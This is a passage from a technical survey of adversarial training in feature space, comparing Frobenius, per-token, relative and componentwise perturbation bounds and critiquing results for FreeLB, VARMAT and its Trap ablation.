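| Per-entry | $1/\sqrt6$ | (0.41, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.41) | 0.57 |

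The Frobenius attacker does best because the Frobenius ball contains all the other balls. Under the per-token bound, the attacker cannot use the second token's share of the budget on the other two. The per-entry attacker wastes even more of the budget, since four of the six entries have zero gradient.

The Frobenius attacker puts 64% of the squared budget on the third token, whose original vector is zero, and none on the second, whose vector is the longest. Because the bound doesn't depend on the size of each token's features, the gradient alone determines this division. If the gradient were zero everywhere except at the third token, the attacker could put the whole budget there. In a sentence of 100 tokens, one token could then move ten times as far as it would if all the tokens moved equally far.

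This freedom is useful for modelling an attacker who changes only one word, but less useful for modelling slight noise throughout a sentence. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) argue for a per-entry bound because it suits the second case better. They introduced typos, swapped words and other common errors into sentences and compared the embeddings before and after. The differences were small and spread fairly evenly over the coordinates, with few extreme values.

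They also trained a classifier on 1,000 customer questions to a bank, perturbing the embeddings under different norms and radii. The best per-entry radius, 0.0001, gave 72.9% accuracy, the best $l_2$ radius gave 70.2%, and the best $l_1$ radius gave 68.1%. Without perturbations, the accuracy was 66.4%. The choice of radius affected accuracy far more than the choice of norm, since a per-entry radius of 0.01 gave only 4.4%.

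### Origins in text classification

Zhang and colleagues take the Frobenius bound from FreeLB, a method for training language models, but the same ball had appeared three years earlier in different notation. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) joined a text's word embeddings into one vector and took a single step of $l_2$ length $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raised the loss fastest. With a fixed radius, the model could make the perturbation negligible by learning very large embeddings. To prevent this, they normalized the embeddings to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the vocabulary, weighting each word by its frequency.

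They said explicitly that this was not a defence, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. They wanted to reduce errors on ordinary text. Adversarial training lowered the error rate for classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random noise lowered it only to 7.20%.

A variant called virtual adversarial training reached an error rate of 5.91%. It uses the perturbation that most changes the model's output. Finding this perturbation doesn't require the correct label, so the model can also train on unlabelled reviews. On the short snippets of the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, however, virtual adversarial training raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%.

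### FreeLB

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to transformers in *FreeLB*. They bounded the perturbation's Frobenius norm, dropped the normalization and took several steps instead of one. They too aimed for accuracy on clean text, although they describe their attacker as strictly stronger than one who edits text. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy in image classification, but earlier work on language had found that it raises it.

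The algorithm takes a radius $\varepsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $K$. For each batch of sentences it works as follows:

1. Look up the word embeddings $X$. Draw a starting perturbation $\eta_0$ by choosing each entry uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ and dividing it by the square root of the number of entries. The result has a norm of about $0.58\,\varepsilon$ and never more than $\varepsilon$.
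2. Run the model on $X$ plus the current perturbation and backpropagate once. This gives two gradients, one for the model's parameters and one for the perturbation.
3. Add $1/K$ of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation by $\alpha$ along its own normalized gradient and project it back into the Frobenius ball.
5. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once, using the total.

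Plain PGD training also computes parameter gradients in every round, but trains only on the final perturbation. FreeLB uses the gradients from all the rounds, so it trains the model on $K$ different perturbations of each sentence with almost no more computation than PGD. It is still several times slower than ordinary training because every round needs a pass through the network. For most tasks, Zhu and colleagues used two or three rounds and a radius between 0.15 and 0.6.

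Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If the selection changes between rounds, each round attacks a slightly different network, so Zhu and colleagues kept the same parts switched off for all $K$ rounds. On CoLA, where a model must judge whether a sentence is grammatical, this raised the median score over five runs from 69.3 to 71.1. Ordinary training scored 67.6.

The main test of FreeLB was GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base, a language model widely used at the time, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, from 88.5 to 88.8. BERT-base gained 3.7 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but lost about a point on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

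### How much the loss rises near each input

Zhu and colleagues also measured how far the loss could rise within a ball around each sentence's embeddings:

$$\Delta L_{\max}(X, \varepsilon) = \max_{\lVert\eta\rVert_F \le \varepsilon} L(X + \eta) - L(X).$$

They compared three versions of RoBERTa-large, one trained without perturbations, one with PGD and one with FreeLB, using only sentences that all three classified correctly. For each sentence, they started with a radius slightly larger than the one used in training and reduced it until the FreeLB model withstood 2,000 steps of PGD. They then ran the same attack on all three models. In a separate check, 100 random starts led to almost the same maximum loss, which suggests that the attack was finding the true maximum. The table gives the median rise in loss, in units of 0.0001.

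| Task | Ordinary training | PGD training | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 5.1 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| CoLA | 6.1 | 128.2 | 1.4 |
| MRPC | 102 | 57 | 36 |

Choosing the radius to suit the FreeLB model favours it, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with radii that suited the PGD model. FreeLB still had the smallest median rise on every task, but a smaller rise did not always mean better accuracy. On MRPC, the FreeLB model scored 91.2%, half a percentage point below the model trained in the ordinary way.

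On CoLA, PGD training did far worse than no defence by this measure, with a median rise in loss 21 times as large. Yet the PGD model scored slightly higher on the task than the ordinary one, 70.8 against 69.9. Its median loss on clean sentences was much higher, at 436 in the table's units compared with 5.2. These median losses imply that the attack lowered the probability of the correct answer from about 95.7% to 94.5% for the PGD model and from 99.95% to 99.89% for the ordinary one, and neither fall would change a typical answer.

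The medians also don't reflect some very large rises in loss. The standard deviation for the ordinary model on CoLA was about 1.3 in plain units of loss, ten times that of the PGD model. PGD training seems to have made the model less confident on typical sentences but less prone to extreme failures. This is a weaker conclusion than the table alone suggests, and the median would be the wrong statistic for judging security with this test.

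### Token-aware training and later results

Li and Qiu (2020) objected in *TAVAT* that a single ball for the whole sentence ignores the different roles that words play. They changed FreeLB in two ways. Their method stores the latest perturbation for each word in the vocabulary and starts from it the next time the word appears, rather than from a random point. It also multiplies each token's perturbation by the ratio of that perturbation's norm to the largest in the sentence. For the Frobenius perturbation in the worked example, the factors would be 0.75, 0 and 1, so the third token would get an even larger share of the perturbation.

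This is nearly the opposite of a per-token bound, which stops any one token from taking too much of the perturbation. Li and Qiu still project the result onto the Frobenius ball, so the scaling changes where the attack searches within the ball but not the ball itself. They then add a second, ordinary FreeLB perturbation with its own limit of $\varepsilon$, so their sum can have a norm of up to $2\varepsilon$. BERT-base scored 80.9 on GLUE with their method and 79.4 with FreeLB. Some of that gain may come from the larger total perturbation.

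FreeLB's benefits have been less consistent on newer models. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 200 examples each. FreeLB raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 68.1 to 76.6 on questions about tweets, but lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 58.9 to 57.0 on questions about Wikipedia passages.

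## Scaling the bound to the size of each input

A perturbation of norm 0.6 is slight for a sentence whose embeddings have norm 10, but it can erase a sentence whose embeddings have norm 0.5. Anyone who bounds feature perturbations therefore has to decide how the radius depends on the input. Let $X$ be the feature matrix of one input, $D$ the number of its entries and $\eta$ the perturbation. Researchers use four rules:

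- an absolute bound, $\lVert\eta\rVert_F \le \varepsilon$, with the same $\varepsilon$ for every input;
- a bound that grows with the square root of the dimension, $\lVert\eta\rVert_F \le \alpha\sqrt D$;
- a relative bound, $\lVert\eta\rVert_F \le \lambda\lVert X\rVert_F$, where $\lambda$ is the attack strength;
- a componentwise relative bound, $|\eta_{ij}| \le \lambda|X_{ij}|$ for every entry.

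In *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017) chose the square-root rule because their sentences varied in length. They normalized every entry of the embeddings to mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected squared norm of a sentence is $D$ and its typical norm is $\sqrt D$. With $\alpha = 1$, the perturbation would be about as large as the sentence. They set $\alpha$ to 0.01 for English newspaper text and for Spanish, and to 0.05 for the other languages. Training on these perturbations improved part-of-speech tagging in all 27 languages they tried, by about a quarter of a percentage point on average.

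Some earlier attacks on raw inputs also measured a perturbation relative to the input. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measured a classifier's robustness as the average of $\lVert r\rVert_2/\lVert x\rVert_2$ over the test images, where $r$ is the smallest change they could find that altered the label of $x$. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) measured the loudness of a perturbation relative to the recording it alters. In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) introduced componentwise relative attacks on images of handwriting, which measure each pixel's change relative to that pixel's value, so a pixel with value zero cannot change.

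*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* by Zhang and colleagues uses the relative bound as its main rule for features. They credit FreeLB for this bound, but Zhu and colleagues trained FreeLB with an absolute bound and used a radius of $0.01\lVert X\rVert_F$ only to check that their attack converged. A relative bound can also apply to each token separately. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) gives each word embedding $w_i$ its own radius, $\alpha\lVert w_i\rVert$.

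### Attack strength in decibels

Engineers describe the size of noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert X\rVert_F}{\lVert\eta\rVert_F}.$$

When the attacker uses the whole relative budget $\lambda$, the signal-to-perturbation ratio is $-20\log_{10}\lambda$ decibels. At 0 decibels the perturbation is as large as the signal, and each additional 20 decibels makes it ten times smaller.

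| $\lambda$ | SNR | Squared norm of the perturbation, as a share of the signal's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40 dB | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 20 dB | 1% |
| 0.2 | 14 dB | 4% |
| 0.5 | 6 dB | 25% |

Attacks on speech recognition often set the perturbation size from a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) fixes an SNR and derives a separate radius for each recording. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) does the same in attacks on the speech recognizer Whisper and describes 40 decibels as very small noise. That SNR corresponds to $\lambda = 0.01$, but the description applies to changes to the waveform. An SNR of 40 decibels for a feature perturbation does not indicate what a listener would hear, because the perturbation is not a sound.

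Even among raw inputs, a ratio large enough to fool one network can be too small to fool another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that successful perturbations had an average ratio of 0.2 for a small convolutional network on MNIST and 0.0019, about a hundredth as much, for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. The average successful perturbation for GoogLeNet was therefore about a fifth of what $\lambda = 0.01$ would allow.

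### How much a relative attack raises the loss

With $G$ again the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, the best first-order step under a Frobenius bound raises the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert G\rVert_F$. Under a relative bound $\varepsilon = \lambda\lVert X\rVert_F$, so

$$\Delta L \approx \lambda\,\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert G\rVert_F.$$

An input is therefore vulnerable to a relative attack when its features are large, when the loss is steep, or both.

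Numerical analysts know this product from the study of rounding errors. Divide it by the loss and you get the relative condition number of the loss,

$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert G\rVert_F}{L},$$

which gives the largest percentage change in the loss, to first order, when the features change by 1%. For confident correct answers $L$ is close to zero, so $\kappa$ can be large although the label is in no danger. The product without the division is usually more informative about an attack.

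Beerens and Higham tested whether a condition number predicts vulnerability. For 1,000 MNIST images that their network classified correctly, they computed the condition number of the classifier's whole output vector, $\lVert A\rVert_2\lVert x\rVert_2/\lVert F(x)\rVert_2$, where $F(x)$ is the output and $A$ is the matrix of its derivatives. They compared this with the relative size of the smallest successful attack they found on each image. The correlation was −0.52, so images with a high condition number tended to need smaller changes, but there were many exceptions. For the componentwise version, the correlations were weaker, at −0.33 and −0.34 depending on the attack.

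They suggest that componentwise attacks need larger perturbations, for which the linear approximation is less accurate. A condition number also describes only how fast the outputs can change, and an attacker needs to know how much they must change to alter the label.

### Rescaling the features

Suppose an engineer multiplies every feature by 10 and makes the next layer divide by 10. In the notation of the earlier sections, $\varphi$ becomes $\varphi' = c\varphi$ and the head $g$ becomes $g'(u) = g(u/c)$, with $c = 10$. For every input,

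$$g'(\varphi'(x)) = g\big(c\,\varphi(x)/c\big) = g(\varphi(x)),$$

so the network gives exactly the same answers as before. A perturbation $\eta$ of the new features has the same effect as $\eta/c$ had on the old ones. A model that withstood every feature perturbation of norm 1 now withstands every one of norm 10, and no user could tell the difference.

Under a relative bound, the engineer gains nothing by scaling the features by $c$. The permitted radius grows by the same factor, so the attacker can do exactly what they could do before. In the formula for the loss, $\lVert X\rVert_F$ is multiplied by $c$ and $\lVert G\rVert_F$ is divided by $c$, so their product stays the same.

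In the three-token example from the previous section, $\lVert X\rVert_F = 10$ and $\lVert G\rVert_F = 1$, so $\lambda = 0.1$ gives the same radius of 1. The table shows the first-order rise in loss for each rule, before and after multiplying the features by 10.

| Bound | First-order rise in loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon\lVert G\rVert_F$ | 1.00 | 0.10 |
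| Square root of dimension, $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha\sqrt D\,\lVert G\rVert_F$ | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Relative, $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert G\rVert_F$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Componentwise relative, $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda\sum_{ij}\lvert X_{ij}\rvert\lvert G_{ij}\rvert$ | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The componentwise attacker is weaker at the same $\lambda$ because the componentwise set always lies inside the relative ball. In this example, the third token has a steep gradient but a zero vector, so it cannot move.

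Networks can learn this loophole during training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on additive perturbations of hidden layers, networks with unbounded activations learned to make those activations very large. They concluded that it was usually better to perturb the input. Rotating the hidden activations avoided the problem, because a rotation moves a vector by a distance proportional to its length, but it regularized the network less well than perturbing the input. Miyato and colleagues prevented the problem for word embeddings by normalizing them. The square-root rule also requires this normalization, because without it $\sqrt D$ has no connection to the size of the features.

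*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) applies the rescaling argument to perturbations of a network's weights. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged, so the paper limits each layer's perturbation to a fixed fraction of that layer's norm. The paper's more practical reason is that weights differ so much in size from layer to layer that no single absolute radius would suit them all.

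A relative bound removes only part of the dependence on coordinates that Gupta and colleagues pointed out. Two networks can compute the same function from features that differ by an invertible matrix $Q$. The relative ball permits equivalent perturbations in both networks if $Q$ rotates the features or scales them all by the same number, but not if it stretches only one feature. The componentwise bound handles a different scaling factor for each feature but not rotations.

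### Offsets, silence and long inputs

Adding a constant to the features changes a relative bound but not an absolute one. Suppose a classifier's features are $(1, 10)$ for one class and $(-1, 10)$ for the other, and the head uses only the sign of the first number. The second number carries no information, but it raises the norm from 1 to $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the attacker has a radius of 1.005, just enough to cross the boundary at distance 1.

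If the encoder subtracts the constant 10 and the head adds it back, the classifier computes the same function. The features now have norm 1, so the radius is 0.1, and the attack fails for any $\lambda$ below 1. A network can therefore improve its score against a relative attack by removing an offset, just as it can against an absolute attack by scaling up its features.

An MNIST digit in which 100 of the 784 pixels are 1 and the rest are 0 has a norm of 10. Stored as black on white, the same digit has a norm of $\sqrt{684} \approx 26.2$, so the same $\lambda$ permits a change 2.6 times as large.

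The componentwise bound depends even more on what a dataset stores as zero. Beerens and Higham wanted an attack that changes only the ink of a handwritten digit, so that the result could pass for the work of a blotchy pen. The bound allows this on MNIST because the dataset stores the background as zero. If the images were inverted, the same bound would fix the ink and let the attacker change the paper. Their method also accepts other tolerances in place of $|x|$, so a user can choose which pixels may change. The bound did not guarantee an inconspicuous result, since minimizing the largest relative change turned large areas of ink grey. Minimizing the $l_2$ norm with the background still fixed gave less noticeable changes.

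One remedy for offsets is to subtract the training set's average feature matrix before measuring the norm. The radius then depends on how far an input's features are from the average. But an input close to the average would have a radius near zero, which allows almost no perturbation.

If an input's features are all zero, the relative radius is zero and no attack is possible, however fragile the model. This could happen with a silent video if the audio encoder turns silence into zeros. The effect is milder for quiet recordings, where turning the volume down a hundredfold also shrinks the permitted perturbation a hundredfold. That is reasonable for noise in the recording, which gets quieter too, but not for hiss from the playback device, which stays the same. A floor such as $\varepsilon = \max(\lambda\lVert X\rVert_F, \varepsilon_0)$ would allow silent inputs to be perturbed, but $\varepsilon_0$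 is an absolute radius, so it brings back the problem of rescaling.

Relative distance is also asymmetric. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an attacker can move from a feature vector of length 10 to one of length 9 in the same direction, but cannot move back, because the radius around the shorter vector is only 0.9.

Length causes a different kind of trouble. If a text has $n$ tokens whose vectors all have norm $r$, then

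$$\lVert X\rVert_F = r\sqrt n, \qquad \varepsilon = \lambda r\sqrt n.$$

Erasing one token takes a perturbation of norm $r$, so the attacker can do it once the text has $n \ge 1/\lambda^2$ tokens. That is 10,000 tokens for $\lambda = 0.01$, 100 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 4 for $\lambda = 0.5$. In longer texts the attacker can erase a fraction $\lambda^2$ of the tokens. Replacing a token with another of the same norm, at right angles to it, takes a perturbation $\sqrt2$ times as large, so the attacker can replace half as many tokens.

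A perturbation that is small in decibels can still be large at one place in the input. A ten-second recording has about 500 speech vectors. If they have equal norms, $\lambda = 0.1$ is enough to erase five of them, or a tenth of a second of speech. $\lambda = 0.2$ is enough to erase 0.4 seconds, which is long enough for a short word, and $\lambda = 0.5$ is enough to erase 2.5 seconds. An attacker who concentrates the perturbation on a few vectors can therefore remove a "not" and change the correct answer.

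An absolute bound has the opposite defect, since a fixed radius spread over more tokens moves each of them less. A separate relative bound for each token, as in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, keeps the average change constant as the number of tokens grows and prevents any token from being erased when $\lambda$ is below 1. However, it excludes attacks that change one word completely and leave the others alone.

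### One rule for several kinds of input

Zhang and colleagues wanted a relative bound because their models combine several modalities, or kinds of input. Some of these have no agreed bound of their own. Bounding the features avoids that problem, but feature norms can differ between modalities. If the video features have norm 100 and the text features norm 1, an absolute radius of 1 is negligible for the video but large enough to erase the text features. A radius proportional to each modality's norm allows the same relative change in each, though the effects may still differ.

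Let $x_m$ be the features of modality $m$, out of $M$. The paper defines the radius as

$$\varepsilon_m = \lambda\lVert x_m\rVert_F$$

and then multiplies it by a weight $w_m$, with the weights of all modalities adding up to 1. Its training algorithm uses $\varepsilon_m = (\lambda/M)\lVert x_m\rVert_F$ instead, which amounts to giving every modality the weight $1/M$. The difference matters when reading the results. With three modalities, $\lambda = 0.5$ then lets each one change by a sixth of its norm. This is an SNR of about 15.6 decibels in place of 6.

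The paper does not state outright whether its tests also divide by $M$, but the results suggest that they do. If the ordinary attack could use the full $\lambda$ on every modality, it could use any perturbation available to the weighted attack described next. Yet the weighted attack did at least as much damage in every comparison.

That attack spends more of the budget where the model is weakest. To first order, the loss rises by

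$$\Delta L \approx \lambda\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\lVert x_m\rVert_F\,\lVert\nabla_{x_m}L\rVert_F,$$

so Zhang and colleagues take the product $\lVert x_m\rVert_F\lVert\nabla_{x_m}L\rVert_F$ as the vulnerability of modality $m$. One pass forwards and one backwards through the network give the products for all modalities. They divide each product by the sum and apply a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights adding up to 1. A temperature $T$ controls how evenly it spreads them.

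Suppose the three products are 6, 3 and 1, and $\lambda = 0.2$. Equal weights raise the loss by 0.67. With $T = 0.5$, as in the paper's tests, the weights are 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, and the loss rises by 0.84. Putting all the weight on the first modality would raise it by 1.2. When the weights must add up to 1, putting all of it on the modality with the largest product always gives the largest rise to first order, so the paper's attack, which spreads the weight, is a deliberate compromise.

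Vulnerability in this sense still depends on offsets. If one encoder adds a large constant to its features, its modality gets a larger budget and looks more vulnerable, although the constant carries no information. On CMU-MOSEI, a dataset for recognizing sentiment in video clips, an undefended model was most vulnerable through its video features. The paper doesn't separate the effect of these features' norm from the effect of their gradient.

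### The VARMAT defence

VARMAT, short for the paper's title, adds a penalty to adversarial training. For each batch it perturbs the features of every modality with a single gradient step, as in FGSM, and projects the result back into the ball of radius $\varepsilon_m$. It then updates the model on the loss at the perturbed features plus

$$\beta\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert\nabla_{x_m}L\rVert_F,$$

where the gradients are those at the clean features. Modalities with steep gradients contribute most to the sum, so the training works hardest on them. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1,000 for CMU-MOSEI and to 50 for the other datasets, according to the size of the gradients in an undefended model.

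They combined the penalty with four existing methods of fast adversarial training, which save time by replacing PGD with a single step. FGSM-RS starts from a random perturbation, while FGSM-EP, FGSM-MEP and FGSM-PCO reuse information from earlier passes through the data. They used each method to train the same multimodal transformer, HighMMT, at $\lambda = 0.01$, then tested it at $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, which are 20 and 50 times the training radius. For comparison, 20 times the usual pixel limit of 8/255 would be 160/255.

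The experiments also used two datasets besides CMU-MOSEI. UR-FUNNY is for recognizing humour from video, text and audio, and AVMNIST pairs images of digits with audio. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under a ten-step PGD attack at $\lambda = 0.5$, without and with the VARMAT penalty.

| Training | CMU-MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | AVMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| FGSM-RS | 55.8 → 68.5 | 40.5 → 56.4 | 1.8 → 3.1 |
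| FGSM-EP | 63.8 → 68.6 | 49.4 → 57.2 | 0.4 → 11.1 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.8 → 67.5 | 46.5 → 54.3 | 1.2 → 4.5 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.7 → 65.6 | 41.2 → 59.6 | 1.2 → 5.7 |

The penalty helped in all twelve cases. Without an attack, the undefended model scored 77.9% on CMU-MOSEI, 64.6% on UR-FUNNY and 69.0% on AVMNIST, and VARMAT changed clean accuracy by less than two points on CMU-MOSEI and UR-FUNNY. At $\lambda = 0.2$ on CMU-MOSEI, ordinary fast training already reached 71.5% to 73.5%, which left less to gain, and VARMAT added one to four points.

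The abstract reports improvements of 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on the three datasets. These are percentage points, and each is the largest gain on its dataset across the four training methods and four attacks tested. The first was measured under PGD and the other two under vulnerability-weighted attacks. Averaged over the four training methods, the gains under PGD were about 6, 12 and 5 points.

On AVMNIST the defence mostly fails. Always guessing the same digit would give about 10% accuracy under any attack, and only one VARMAT model beat that under PGD. That model, trained with FGSM-EP, also lost 5.6 points of clean accuracy, and the weighted attack reduced its accuracy to 8.5%. If the tests divide $\lambda$ by the number of modalities, the comparison with the other datasets is not quite fair, because AVMNIST has only two modalities and each may change by a quarter of its norm instead of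 a sixth.

The attacks were also fairly weak. PGD took ten steps of length $\varepsilon/10$ from the clean features, so it could reach the edge of the ball only by moving in a straight line. The paper mentions no random restarts and no attack designed against the gradient penalty. Penalizing the slope at the clean features could leave steep regions a little further out, which a short attack may miss. The attack in FreeLB's measurements was 200 times as long. A better attack might lower the figures in the table considerably.

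Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler ways to use vulnerability on CMU-MOSEI. Penalizing only the most vulnerable modality gave between 62.6% and 66.8% under PGD at $\lambda = 0.5$, slightly less than VARMAT. Training directly on the weighted attack gave between 17.5% and 52.1%, which was worse than ordinary fast training for every method. They had expected a conflict because the budgets change between epochs while most of the methods reuse old perturbations. This conflict cannot fully explain the poor results, since FGSM-RS also did poorly and, by their account, does not reuse perturbations.

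### The "Trap" ablation

The attacker's gain depends on the product $\lVert x_m\rVert_F\lVert\nabla_{x_m}L\rVert_F$. Zhang and colleagues also tested a penalty on this product, rather than on the gradient alone, and called it Trap. They warned that a network could reduce the product by shrinking its features towards zero, which would make the features less expressive and encourage overfitting.

They attacked the Trap and VARMAT models on CMU-MOSEI in feature space and, separately, on the raw inputs. The input-space attack used the same relative rule, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

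| Training | Features: Trap | Features: VARMAT | Inputs: Trap | Inputs: VARMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 75.83 | 68.49 | 7.15 | 9.58 |
| FGSM-EP | 74.52 | 68.58 | 29.51 | 50.03 |
| FGSM-MEP | 74.31 | 67.46 | 13.74 | 39.33 |
| FGSM-PCO | 72.80 | 65.58 | 2.76 | 53.67 |

With every training method, Trap was six or seven points better in feature space but worse in input space, so anyone who ran only the feature-space test would have chosen the wrong model. With FGSM-PCO, a model that withstood large feature perturbations 73% of the time withstood the input-space attack less than 3% of the time.

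VARMAT has the same problem. Combined with FGSM-RS, which produced its largest gain on this dataset, it scored 68.49% in feature space and 9.58% in input space. The paper gives no input-space scores for undefended models or for fast training without a penalty, so we cannot tell whether VARMAT made the model more robust to changed inputs or Trap made it less robust. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbed inputs may fall outside the natural range of a modality, which probably makes the test harsher than a real attack.

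They interpret the results as overfitting to the constraint of the feature-space attack, and the numbers support this. Shrinking norms are a less convincing cause because, by the rescaling argument, if all the features shrink by the same factor and the head compensates, the product stays the same. The penalty would then have no benefit, and the relative attack would succeed exactly as often as before.

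Perhaps the head does not compensate. Consider a linear head without a constant term, which decides by the sign of $w \cdot u$ for features $u$. As $u$ shrinks, the model becomes less confident and the product $\lVert u\rVert\lVert\nabla_u L\rVert$ does fall towards zero. But a relative attack can change the score by at most $\lambda\lVert u\rVert\lVert w\rVert$, so the label is safe when

$$\frac{|w \cdot u|}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert} > \lambda.$$

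The left-hand side depends only on the angle between $u$ and $w$, not on the length of $u$. The penalty would be satisfied, but robust accuracy would not change.

If the score includes a constant term $b$, shrinking the features far enough makes the output depend only on $b$, so the model gives the same answer for every input. Fawzi and colleagues note that a constant classifier is perfectly robust but useless. This behavior would explain why Trap scored nearly the same with and without a feature-space attack, but it cannot explain the other half of the table, because a constant classifier would also have kept its score when the inputs changed.

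Smaller norms can help against a relative attack if the distance to the decision boundary does not shrink in proportion, as when an offset is removed. In the example with features $(1, 10)$ and $(-1, 10)$, dropping the 10 reduces the product tenfold and the attacker's radius with it, while the gradient and the distance to the boundary stay the same. The model looks much more robust in feature space, yet it computes the same function of its input and is just as easy to fool by perturbing the input. Trap directly rewards removing the offset, while a penalty on the gradient alone does not.

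The chain rule shows what else the penalty leaves open. Let $z$ be the raw input and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the encoder, so that $X = \varphi(z)$ and the loss has gradient $J^\top G$ with respect to $z$. Then

$$\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_z L\rVert \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{\lVert J\rVert_2\,\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert X\rVert_F}}_{\text{encoder}} \times \underbrace{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert G\rVert_F}_{\text{head}}.$$

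The left-hand side governs a relative attack on the input. The encoder's factor is its relative condition number, which measures how much the encoder can magnify a relative change. Trap penalizes only the head's factor. Dropping an offset lowers the head's factor and raises the encoder's by exactly as much. The network can also make the encoder steeper, so that a small change to the input moves the features out of the region where the head is stable. A stable head behind a steep encoder would produce the table's high scores in feature space and low scores at the input.

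The gradient penalty in VARMAT also has a loophole. Multiplying the features by 10 and dividing them by 10 in the head cuts the penalty to a tenth without changing any answer. This rescaling leaves Trap's product unchanged, so VARMAT kept the penalty that a network can reduce by inflating its features and rejected the one it can reduce by removing offsets. Inflating the features has no effect on a relative attack, so it cannot explain VARMAT's higher scores. The penalty must also have changed the head in some more useful way.

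The ablation reports only robust accuracies, which don't show which mechanism was at work. Comparing feature norms before and after subtracting the mean feature vector would show whether Trap had removed an offset, and measuring how far the features move when the input changes slightly would show whether the encoder had become steeper.

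## Which feature perturbations a real input can produce

Models trained with the Trap penalty withstood large feature perturbations but often failed when the attacker changed their raw inputs. When a model survives the first attack on a clip and fails the second, there are only two possible explanations. Either the input-space attack moved the features outside the ball that the feature-space attack could search, or the ball contained harmful features that a ten-step attack missed. To see when the first can happen, compare two sets:

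$$R(x,\varepsilon) = \{\varphi(x') : \lVert x'-x\rVert_p \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad F(x,\rho) = \{u : \lVert u-\varphi(x)\rVert \le \rho\}.$$

The set of reachable features, $R$, contains the features that inputs in the pixel ball produce. $F$ is a ball of radius $\rho$ around the clean features. A pixel-space attacker chooses from $R$, and a feature-space attacker chooses from $F$.

### The inclusion that always holds

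The Lipschitz constant $L$ of $\varphi$ is the largest factor by which $\varphi$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. For any $x'$ in the pixel ball,

$$\lVert\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert \le L\varepsilon,$$

so $R(x,\varepsilon)$ lies inside $F(x, L\varepsilon)$. If the head gives the right label everywhere in the feature ball of radius $L\varepsilon$, the whole model gives the right label everywhere in the pixel ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The proof makes no assumption about the head, and it needs the inequality only for inputs inside the pixel ball, where the stretch may be smaller than elsewhere.

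$L$ depends on the norms used for the inputs and the features. Researchers often compute it with $l_2$ norms for both, but the usual pixel limit is in $l_\infty$. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $l_2$ norm of 1.74, so an encoder with an $l_2$ constant of 10 needs a feature radius of 17.4, not the 0.31 obtained by multiplying 10 by 8/255.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, call the furthest that a permitted input can move the features the *effective perturbation budget*:

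$$\max_{\lVert a\rVert \le \varepsilon} \lVert\varphi(x+a)-\varphi(x)\rVert \;\le\; L\varepsilon.$$

The largest feature change an attacker can cause is the radius of the smallest ball around the clean features that contains every reachable point. With this radius, a bound for linear classifiers extends to deep networks. For two classes, logistic loss and a linear head with weights $w$, moving the features by at most $\rho$ in $l_2$ norm raises the loss by at most $\rho\lVert w\rVert_2$. If the feature extractor has $l_2$ Lipschitz constant $L$, an attacker with an $l_2$ pixel budget of $\varepsilon$ can move the features by at most $\varepsilon L$, and so can raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon L\lVert w\rVert_2$.

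Although $L$ is hard to find, a feature radius of $L\varepsilon$ also avoids two problems from the previous section. Multiplying all the features by 10 multiplies both $L$ and the radius by 10. Adding a constant to the features doesn't change $L$, whereas it inflates a relative bound.

### Why the radius is usually too large

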